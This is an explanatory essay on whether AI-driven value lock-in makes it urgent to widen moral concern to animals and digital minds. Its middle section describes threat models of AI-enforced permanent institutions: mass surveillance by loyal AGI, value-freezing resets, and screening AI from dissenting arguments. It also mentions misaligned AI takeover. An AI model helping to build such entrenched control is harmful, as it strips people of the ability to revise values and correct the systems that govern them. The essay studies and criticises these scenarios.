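# Does the prospect of AI value lock-in make it urgent to widen humanity's moral circle now?

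## The argument that time is short for animals and digital minds

The "moral circle" is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts as mattering for their own sake. Most people place their family near the centre, strangers further out, and many animals at the edge or outside it. Moral circle expansion is the deliberate effort to bring more beings into the circle or give more weight to those already in it. Its advocates have mostly focused on present harms, especially on factory farms. Some also argue that advanced AI could soon lock in the values that govern the long-term future, so concern for animals and possible digital minds has to spread before then.

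In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how values might stay fixed. A dominant government or alliance writes a constitution, builds an AI to enforce it, puts the police and military robots under that AI's control, and keeps copies of the original AI to check later versions for drift. MacAskill doesn't specify what the constitution says, but if it protected only humans, pigs would have no standing under it, and neither would digital minds, however much they could suffer. Even if a later generation found this monstrous, the AI could stop them from changing it, unless the drafters had allowed for amendment.

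In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) count over 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fishes, compared with roughly 8 billion humans. They also cite an estimate that humanity could number 10³⁸ if it spread across our local supercluster of galaxies, and note that the same resources could run many more minds if those minds were simpler than ours.

The argument includes animals because they are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It would include some digital minds for the same reason. Digital minds are minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or copies of brains, and they may have interests of their own. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes them as still largely hypothetical. It says today's AI systems have moral standing only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are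 wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. Here, "nonhumans" means animals and sentient digital minds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, whether or not those goals are good, so solving alignment does not by itself help animals. One contributor to the *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), an online discussion, thought a capable AGI might come to care about animals through its own reasoning, but worried that an AGI well aligned with today's human values would leave them no better off.

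### What it would mean to lock in values

MacAskill takes the best definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* also counts cases that eventually end, provided they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is.

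This differs from the better-known wording in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Ord's test is about ability, so applying it requires deciding whose options count and what those options are, which is hard when the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. For example, rulers might be able to extend legal protection to animals tomorrow but never do so. On Ord's wording, it is unclear whether anything is locked in, since the change is easy for them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how probable the change is, and by that measure the exclusion of animals is locked in.

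They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. This gap is serious when the definition is applied to nonhumans, because a civilisation that had reflected carefully and decided to protect every sentient being would also count as locked in, and advocates of moral circle expansion do not object to that kind of lock-in.

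MacAskill prefers the broader term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have been otherwise, last extremely long and predictably change the future's expected value. For example, which country comes to dominate after AGI could shift how good the future is likely to be, even if laws and governments keep changing afterwards.

None of this establishes that lock-in is coming. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that their claims mostly concern whether it is feasible, and they discuss its likelihood only briefly. Evidence that lock-in is possible doesn't show that it is likely soon, and does little to show that moral advocacy today is the right response.

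### How a deadline changes the value of advocacy

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presents a way to assess the long-run value of an action, which MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) set out more formally in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Significance is the average value per unit of time of the state of affairs the action brings about. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the degree to which the state would not have come about without the action. The product of the three is the value attributable to the action.

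Contingency is the factor that tends to be low. Suppose campaigners win a law that frees hens from cages, and the law lasts a thousand years. If a similar law would have passed thirty years later without them, they can take credit for only thirty years, or 3% of the law's life. But if values become fixed during those thirty years, the later law will never pass, and the campaigners make a difference for as long as the lock-in holds. In a footnote, Anthis and Paez make the general point that speeding up moral change can alter its direction if it affects which values humanity holds at lock-in.

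Michael Plant (2023), in a review of *What We Owe The Future*, doubts that anyone has ever had influence of this kind and finds no historical example in the book that convincingly meets all three criteria. The book's longest example is the abolition of slavery. Plant generously supposes that the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, but notes that this is still short for a book with a million-year view. Animal rights is a weaker example because Plant thinks others would have had the same ideas within decades if Peter Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975. MacAskill answers that civilisation is unusually malleable now and will soon become fixed, partly because of AGI, which sounds to Plant like special pleading. Plant's objection is fair as a reading of the historical record, but it cannot settle whether AGI would make the future unlike the past, and the hen example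 shows how much depends on that.

### Four premises

Put in order, the argument for urgency runs as follows.

1. AI may fix the values that govern the long-term future, and may do so soon.
2. Without further effort, those values may leave out many nonhumans.
3. Effort now can change which values AI fixes.
4. Later effort would come too late, or would do less.

The argument for urgency needs all four of these premises. If AI will not fix values soon, it creates no deadline. If the moral circle will widen far enough by itself, advocates have nothing to correct. If nobody can influence the outcome, the deadline exists but knowing about it is useless. And if effort in ten or fifty years would work as well as effort today, people who care about nonhumans can reasonably work on something more pressing first.

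The fourth premise is needed to show that the work is urgent as well as important. A campaign to extend the human-only constitution to pigs would be important whenever pigs were suffering under it, but urgent only if the chance to change the text was closing. Someone can accept that the treatment of digital minds may be among the largest moral questions humanity will face and still think that this is not the right year to work on it.

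The fourth premise doesn't follow from the first. Lock-in might fix a procedure for making decisions rather than the decisions themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, the process by which people (or AI acting for them) examine and revise their values. Under such an institution, advocates for animals could still succeed later if they fail now. Also, if lock-in is fifteen years away, work done in year ten might achieve more than work done in year one, because it will be clearer by then who will make the decisions. However, the fourth premise can hold without a sharp moment of lock-in, as long as persuasion steadily gets harder.

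Advocates who make this argument today tend to assert its first and fourth premises together. The forum post *AGI x Animal Welfare* says that AGIs powerful enough to lock in values, at least partially, could exist within this decade. It concludes that people concerned about animals or digital sentience should consider approaching those most likely to shape the first such systems, including staff at the leading AI companies.

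### The reply to "values can wait"

Jacy Reese Anthis's *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018) is an early and influential version of the argument. Anthis had co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to widen the moral circle, and was writing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Those who cared about the far future mostly worked on preventing extinction, especially through AI alignment, but Anthis tentatively ranked moral circle expansion higher.

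One objection was about sequence. Build AGI safely first, it went, and worry about values afterwards; a world that gets the AI wrong may have no afterwards in which to worry about anything. Anthis agreed that alignment is time-sensitive and replied that values are time-sensitive as well, because the chance to change them could close in any of three ways:

- AI designers might fix an AGI's values, or make them independent of what other people think. The values might still respond to new facts or to the designers' own reflection, but not to public argument.
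- Humanity might send out colony ships that travel too fast for anyone to correct them as moral views change.
- Society might become so large and dispersed that the means of social change we have on Earth stop working.

Only the first of these is value lock-in in the strict sense. A scattered civilisation could hold a wider range of values than ours does, but nobody would be able to reach the worst parts of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count permanent loss of global coordination as a lock-in event, though it locks in the lack of coordination rather than any particular values.

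Anthis rejected a stronger form of the objection, which holds that people today can count on later generations to do their share. Anthis argued that we cannot make a deal with our successors in which we handle alignment and they handle animals in return. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested keeping options open and leaving the big decisions to wiser future generations. Anthis wrote that this reasoning assumes those generations will decide well, which is the point in dispute.

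This support for the fourth premise is suggestive but thin. The three routes are only possibilities. Anthis guessed that an "intelligence explosion", rapid runaway growth in AI capability, had a significant chance of bringing value lock-in, but gave no figure and said the essay's views were mostly intuitions. Anthis also thought technical research was probably easier than changing society, and called that the strongest argument for working on alignment instead.

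### Does concern spread from one group to another?

Three years later, *On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals* (MichaelA, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, broke the reasoning into premises so that readers could dispute them one at a time. Most of the suffering and wellbeing that ever occurs may lie more than a century ahead, in beings that humans by default care little about, such as artificial minds or wild animals on terraformed planets. If so, widening the moral circle to include them could matter enormously, and it may be urgent because lock-in could come relatively soon. The last premise, which adds to the four above, is that getting people to care about farmed animals, or ending factory farming, makes future decision-makers more likely to care about all sentient beings. Together, the premises imply that work for farmed animals could be both extremely important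 and urgent.

The argument depends heavily on the extra premise. Anthis does not expect the factory farming of biological animals to continue into the far future, because it is an inefficient way to make animal products. In that case, a campaign for hens would have little direct effect on the far future, and its long-run value would depend on whether the concern it creates extends from hens to very different beings.

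Anthis and Paez offer two kinds of evidence that extending moral concern to one group leads people to extend it to others. The first is historical. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and the American antislavery advocate George Thorndike Angell founded its Massachusetts counterpart. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for abolition, women's equality and the consideration of animals. Anthis and Paez concede that an outside cause such as economic growth may have driven all these changes, but they cite historical work showing that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Britain outlawed it in 1807, which suggests that moral pressure ended it. This is a good reply to an economic account of abolition, but it does not show that abolition made people kinder to animals.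 The careers of a few reformers may show only that some people have wide sympathies to begin with.

The second kind is psychological. Prejudice against other species tends to go with racism, sexism and a preference for hierarchy between groups, and belief in a sharp divide between humans and animals predicts racial prejudice in both children and adults. Anthis and Paez conclude that concern for one population "may be interlinked" with concern for others, and that concern for farmed animals may lead to concern for future sentient beings. But these are correlations, and as MichaelA points out, they could reflect where people's moral circles started rather than how they grew. A more direct test would be to show people a case for caring about one kind of being and then measure whether they care more about another.

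Anthis and Paez themselves expect any spread of moral concern to be uneven. Westerners recoil at eating dogs but barely discuss the welfare of fish. Concern has also shrunk in some cases. Some societies now give less weight to dead ancestors than they once did, and some Roman philosophers extended natural rights to all animals, while modern philosophers excluded them.

Anthis and Paez describe the moral circle as something more like a gradient with many dimensions than a single line moving outward. If they are right, a push to widen moral concern would not necessarily bring it closer to digital minds. They also separate the circle people report from the circle their choices reveal. The reported circle appears to be widening to animals in some societies, but they judge that the revealed circle has clearly narrowed once the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms are counted.

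"Widening the circle" can also mean that a being counts at all, that it counts for more, or that people understand what is good for it. A constitution might list hens among the protected but give them so little weight that any human convenience outranks them. Or it might give them real weight but rest on a mistaken idea of what they need. That mistake looks the easiest to repair after a lock-in, since people who want hens to do well have a reason to learn more about them, while people whose values leave hens out have no such reason. A small, fixed weight is harder to judge, and the harm it did would depend largely on how cheap it had become to treat hens well.

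## How AI could fix values, and how likely that is soon

A constitution that undervalues hens does lasting damage only if people can't change it for a very long time. No constitution has yet stayed unchanged for that long. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve one for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution to do so. They argue that roughly human-level AI would be enough.

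### How an institution could hold its values still

The founders would need a record of their values detailed enough to settle cases that nobody foresaw. Written texts do this poorly. People still read the Bible, for example, but they can't ask the people who wrote it about new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing values in a mind that can answer such questions, either an emulated human brain or, more likely at first, an AI that has spent a long time discussing edge cases with the founders.

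Digital storage would keep that mind from decaying. If a computer holds several copies of each piece of data and uses the version that most copies share, the chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, and an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

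The founders would then need AI systems that pursue the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this for advanced AI, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. An institution without rivals could ban unaligned AI, which would let it use slow, inefficient methods to check its own systems. The AI's values also wouldn't have to match the ruler's perfectly, since a ruler might prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to a long line of human successors who each share them a little less. If alignment fails altogether, the three researchers expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

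Keeping an AI's values fixed while it learns looks harder. Human values seem to be intertwined with habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, new experience could shift them. The institution could restart an untouched copy of the original for each difficult or high-stakes case. It could also brief several copies in different ways, let them argue, and take a majority vote. Voting removes drift that is effectively random, but it can't help if the same fact shifts every copy's values in the same direction.

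An AI enforcing a human-only constitution might learn more about fish and begin to rule in their favour. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that whether this is drift or a proper response to evidence depends on the original goal. A cautious institution could avoid the question by keeping its AI systems away from troublesome arguments or, in the extreme case, by halting philosophy. Even incoherent values could last that way. Advocates for animals should find this the most worrying part of the design, because such an institution would screen out arguments like theirs.

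The design could also harm digital minds directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that constantly resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They think it might be feasible to design systems that this treatment would not harm, but they don't pursue the question further.

Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build far more loyal AGI workers than there are humans and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution kept others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. An asteroid or supervolcano would be less of a threat to it than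 to us, since computers can run on nuclear power while dust blocks the sun. An alien civilisation might be strong enough to disrupt it.

### Why past causes of change might stop

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the threats that brought down past regimes that hoped to last forever, which would make those collapses weaker evidence against lock-in than they look. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign armies to fear. Coups succeed when soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and AI forces aligned with the regime would do neither. New technology can also weaken those in power, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread, but a society that had already invented everything would not face that threat. Well before then, a dominant coalition might be so far ahead that no invention would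 let a weak faction overtake it.

The cited evidence is mixed on how much leaders' deaths limit lock-in. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to keep a dictator in power, and lock-in would depend mostly on loyal AI forces and the absence of rivals.

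Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that storage and defence "seem solid". They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could last that long without learning much. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, and they put the chance that this is feasible at 20% or more.

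Those figures concern whether anyone could build such an institution, not whether anyone will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that almost nobody may want one they couldn't alter after changing their minds.

### Why "eventually" does not mean "soon"

Their one general argument about likelihood is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably end up in one over a long enough time. The arithmetic is right, but we can infer little from it about this century. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of lock-in within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an illustrative 0.1% a year, that is about 63% over 1,000 years but only 2% over 20. For a 50% chance of lock-in within 20 years, the yearly chance would have to be about 3.4%.

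The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance of lock-in staying fixed. If the chance starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, because societies learn to guard against lock-in, the total never rises above about 18%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society in which the stable states have become permanently unlikely has already stabilised something. But that may be its own openness to change, which advocates for animals could accept.

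Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, suggests how the argument might apply to the near term. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he points out that digital people could run much faster than humans, so a great deal of time might pass for them before 2100. If AI made history run fifty times faster, 20 calendar years would hold 1,000 years of events, and the 2% would become 63%. That requires AI to speed up politics as well as thought. The case for a deadline therefore has to rest on specific claims about AI rather than on the passage of time alone.

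### MacAskill's case for this century

*What We Owe the Future* compares history to molten glass, which is soft now but will later harden. The philosopher Eric Schliesser calls this claim contentious in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). The book's case for it rests mostly on AGI. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book's discussion of lock-in at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). People might build AGI agents that share their goals, specify an AGI's goals by hand, or upload their own minds, and then make as many copies as they liked. One value system might come to dominate the world, perhaps by conquest, and no rival would then be left to dislodge it.

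Rulers have often wanted something like this. MacAskill notes that Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 of them, and that Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. AGI would give a persecutor better tools, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* also describes ways values could last without persecution.

One way values could become fixed is through people choosing the preferences of the AI systems that succeed them, and perhaps those of their own children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older generations die, and MacAskill worries that moral progress may work the same way. A generation that sees nothing wrong with factory farming could build successors who share that view, without censoring anyone. People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could make their own faith immune to evidence, and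 social pressure might push less zealous people to lock in their views too.

Space settlement could also lock in values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, whether they claim them, buy them at auction or receive them through a formal allocation. Others might then be unable to stop a settler who ran digital minds in misery. Settlement could begin soon after AI sets off explosive industrial growth. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

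MacAskill adds that a regime could become permanent even if it can only secure power for a limited time at first. For example, a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The first decade may be easy to justify, because new bioweapons and rapid upheaval would give leaders good reasons to build surveillance systems. They could later use these systems to stay in power.

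Longer terms aren't enough, though. If each stage carried a 10% risk of collapse, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. So the idea requires rulers to get better at holding power faster than new dangers appear. AGI might make that possible, but no past regime has shown it can be done.

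If it can, the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. MacAskill thinks the American founding may turn out to have been such a point, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. That example is more hopeful for nonhumans than it first appears, since the US Constitution has lasted partly because people could amend it, and they used amendments to extend rights to people its drafters had left out.

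MacAskill considers it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have such lasting effects, but gives no probability of lock-in. His closest estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. A fall of a third could reflect either a one-in-three chance that events settle everything, and otherwise nothing, or a certainty that they narrow the range somewhat. The estimate covers everything that makes a future better or worse, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing would concern animals or digital minds.

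### When AGI might arrive

MacAskill relied on AGI forecasts from 2025, and some forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

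Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that outcome unlikely, and is less comfortable endorsing METR's findings than at first, when Tadepalli largely agreed with them. METR studied the automation of AI research, and a system that excels at that may still lack the data to master other fields. Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

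A larger panel gave much later dates in a survey that closed in May, before METR's report. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Without that assumption, the chances are roughly 20% and 40%. The survey's definition of AGI was also less demanding than AI that does every task as cheaply as a human, since it excluded physical work and allowed the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour.

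Forecasts like these have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had predicted even slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

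The panel's dates are therefore probably too late, and anyone planning for animals or digital minds should take the possibility of AGI within ten years seriously. Lock-in that soon is less likely. A regime would need obedient robots as well as capable software, enough power to impose its values, and leaders who wanted to make those values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also say that AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop than AGI.

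### Would AGI be enough?

Hanson doubts that immortal AI would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly, and software, which never dies, keeps changing and "consistently rots". This is a fair criticism of the passages in *What We Owe the Future* that rely on AGI's immortality. It is weaker against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who rely on error correction and resets. Old software often fails because the world has changed around it, while a stored copy still runs as before on the old machine. But an AI that enforces a constitution has to judge a changing world, so it has to learn without its values drifting, and this is the step Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least confident about.

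Hanson also argues that only one of MacAskill's scenarios could let a single power impose its values everywhere. In that scenario, often called "foom", one AI rapidly leaps past everyone else, and Hanson is sceptical of it. Karnofsky had already suggested that a few months' lead in AI that automates research might become equivalent to a lead of several centuries in technology. MacAskill later made a similar case for a leading country or alliance, which wouldn't require a single AI to outpace all others. METR's figures make rapid acceleration more plausible than it was in 2022, but they don't show that one group would pull ahead, because no developer gains a decisive lead if several speed up together.

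If nobody takes over, competition continues, and Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove this source of change than the others. Death, disorder and natural disasters might all fade, as might the urge to improve society once there was little left to improve, but rivals could still attack. Karnofsky suggests that competition could stop being a source of change if one power wins, the great powers divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements prove easy to defend. Hanson notes that even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That rules out permanent lock-in, but a billion years is easily long enough under a definition that requires millions.

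Competition could also fix values by itself, as the most competitive values crowd out the rest. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except strive for resources. Advocacy would have little influence on such a future, because concern for weaker beings would tend to survive only where it didn't put its holders at a disadvantage.

Perhaps Hanson's most awkward objection is to the proposed remedy for lock-in. *What We Owe the Future* recommends a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a safe and stable world debates what a good future would be. It also accepts that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could easily freeze them itself, and guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition.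 Even an institution designed to stay open to voting and moral reflection would need the same enforcement tools, and whoever controlled them could close it. MacAskill partly agrees in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which argues that even without a dictator, worldwide institutions could last longer because they have no outside competitors. Advocates of a global, AI-enforced treaty to protect animals would be helping to build such enforcement tools before knowing who will control them.

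Karnofsky calls the original series' treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and remains "far from confident" in the fuller account. Karnofsky thinks most of the case for calling this the most important century holds even without lock-in, because people alive now would still have the last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That reasoning gives less support to the claim that the moral circle must widen now. If billions of years of unpredictable change lie ahead, the circle may later widen or shrink, however wide it is at the start.

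## Whether nonhumans would be left out without further effort

Locking in a wide moral circle would benefit animals. The case for urgency therefore depends on its second premise, that the values AI fixes may leave out many nonhumans unless someone works to include them. Many animal advocates expect animals to be included in the long run. They see concern for animals as the next step after the end of slavery and votes for women, and assume that society will come to share it. If they are right, lock-in threatens animals only if it happens before then.

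### What the end of slavery can show

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that even the end of slavery wasn't inevitable, and that thinkers, politicians, activists and enslaved rebels brought it about. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, by the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, explains where this view comes from. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas spread after American independence. Research in the 1970s disproved the first claim by showing that slavery was still profitable.

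MacAskill draws heavily on a later book, Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown calls the movement's origins "deeply contingent" and ties them to the American Revolution. The war made slavery and freedom central to political argument, and its aftermath made Britons more willing to reform their empire on moral grounds. Evangelicals then took up abolition partly to make piety fashionable, and Quakers partly to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

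According to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But Brown stresses the unusual historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it. No campaigner could have arranged for Britain to lose its American colonies. If mass opposition depends mainly on moments like that, being ready for one may matter more to advocates for animals than starting early.

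*What We Owe the Past*, a hostile essay in the journal *Logos*, criticizes MacAskill's use of sources. MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, but Blackburn describes his findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged guerrilla theatre against slave owners. Lay's biographer, Marcus Rediker, presents this campaign as part of a wider revolt against marketplace values, which MacAskill leaves out. The essay's underlying objection is that MacAskill treats moral and economic causes as if they worked separately.

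This does more damage to MacAskill's scholarship than to the claim of contingency, since Brown's account doesn't need the two kinds of cause to be separate. But it does expose a gap, because Brown's evidence concerns how the British movement began, not whether slavery would have outlasted industrialisation without it. Economic history bears directly on that second question. The same question arises for animals, because animal farming might end without any moral change if it became unprofitable.

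Brown thinks most eighteenth-century Britons sensed that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as many people today dislike factory farming and still buy its products. The parallel with animals fails in one respect, because enslaved people rebelled, and some who gained their freedom campaigned against slavery. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that humans kill some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or strike. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain, even about servitude that was bad for them.

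MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that the forces behind past moral progress will keep working. Perhaps liberal values spread because societies that held them did better economically. That advantage might disappear once human labour has no economic value. Moral progress so far has also not prevented the rise of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. The history of abolition is good evidence that moral change can fail to happen, but it doesn't show how likely animals are to be left out.

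### Minds that attract no sympathy

In the 2018 essay, Anthis expected the moral circle to keep widening, and thought powerful beings in the far future would quite likely care a lot about elephants and chimpanzees, or whatever beings had a similar appeal by then. Anthis worried about sentient beings without that appeal, such as a sophisticated asteroid-mining program with no face or other familiar sign of feeling. People might accept that it could suffer but be unwilling to give up much to prevent it.

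Anthis is also pessimistic because the powerful have always used the weak. Future rulers might want sentient beings for labour, experiments, war games or religious purposes, or as hostages to threaten a rival who cared about them. Suffering could even be useful to them. Evolution seems to have relied heavily on pain, so Anthis thought punishment might motivate a digital workforce better than reward.

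An obvious reply is that machines without feelings would do the same work more cheaply. Anthis accepts a strong tendency towards efficiency, but thinks people get more satisfaction from power over sentient beings than over barren landscapes. That may explain some cruelty, but probably not a whole economy built on it. The argument from pain is weaker still, because an engineer, unlike natural selection, wouldn't have to start from existing animals and could motivate a worker in a different way, or build one that needed no motivation. The asteroid miner is the more convincing case, because it requires only that people neglect what they don't notice, as they already do with fish.

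Anthis also remarks that nobody ever answers the case for a wider moral circle by saying they prefer a small one. For most people, a narrow circle seems to be a casual attitude, which Anthis takes as a sign that advocates can change it. But this also weakens the case for pessimism, because a little careful thought might change such an attitude without a campaign, especially if an AI did the thinking.

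### Would a reflective AI correct its makers?

Gregory Lewis argued against Anthis's essay in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that less prejudiced designers would, other things being equal, build a better AI. But he argued that designers who cared only about humans might still give their AI the means to learn better values than their own, and that caring about every sentient being might not stop designers from being selfish or reckless, or from getting caught up in an arms race. Lewis said that to rank moral circle expansion alongside AI safety research, one would have to believe in "AI immaculate conception", the idea that only morally faultless makers can produce an AI that makes no serious moral mistake.

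Another commenter argued that the exclusion would last only if a good argument could persuade the designers to widen their circle, they preferred not to be persuaded, and the AI followed that preference. A religious believer might want to go on believing even if evidence could change their mind, but the commenter found it hard to imagine anyone feeling that way about leaving out animals.

Anthis replied that the designers need not feel that way. They would only have to answer "no" if someone asked whether they were wrong about which beings matter, and then build the AI accordingly. Anthis also doubted that reflection would reliably correct the mistake. One well-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Anthis thought the result could still depend heavily on people's values at the start. Brian Tomasik,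 who writes about reducing suffering, agreed that people may "imprint" on the values of their culture, and expected ordinary politics and economics to shape the future more than philosophical reflection.

If the process can go wrong like this, one alternative is to repair it. The sceptical commenter suggested designing a form of reflection that reaches a wide moral circle wherever it starts, and treating any failure to do so as a serious bug. Others in the discussion saw a trade-off between widening the circle and keeping people's trust. If the process concluded that insects outweigh humans, most people would think it had abandoned their values, and a process that stayed close enough to those values to keep their trust might never reach such a conclusion.

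Whether Lewis or Anthis is right depends on how much people's starting values affect the conclusions they reach through reflection. If people with very different values would all come to include every sentient being, the priority is to make sure they reflect before anything becomes permanent, and the width of the circle today matters much less. If they would reach different conclusions, each person whom advocates persuade before lock-in could make a lasting difference.

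Some designs would skip reflection. A later commenter pointed to *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences and gives weight to animals insofar as humans care about them. Someone who has never thought about fish would add nothing to the weight such an AI gives them. Advocacy before lock-in would therefore matter a great deal under this design, even if reflection would have led everyone to care about animals.

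### Convergence, and the alternative of trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest recent treatment of this question. They think it unlikely, even under favourable conditions, that most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

They put little weight on how much people agree today. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president received a revelation after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views could be close today even if further reflection would drive them far apart.

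Superintelligent advisers might not make people's moral views converge. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone could tell an AI to assume that biological humans come first when it reflects on ethics. Others might ignore the AI's conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person who suspects that endless reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over a stranger. That person would probably still favour their partner, for example by buying them a birthday present.

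The central argument considers both the possibility that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks and the possibility that they don't. If they do, the truth would probably strike most people as strange, and they might refuse to act on it or prefer not to find out. If they don't, nothing obvious would lead different people to the same conclusions after reflection. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which physical systems produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

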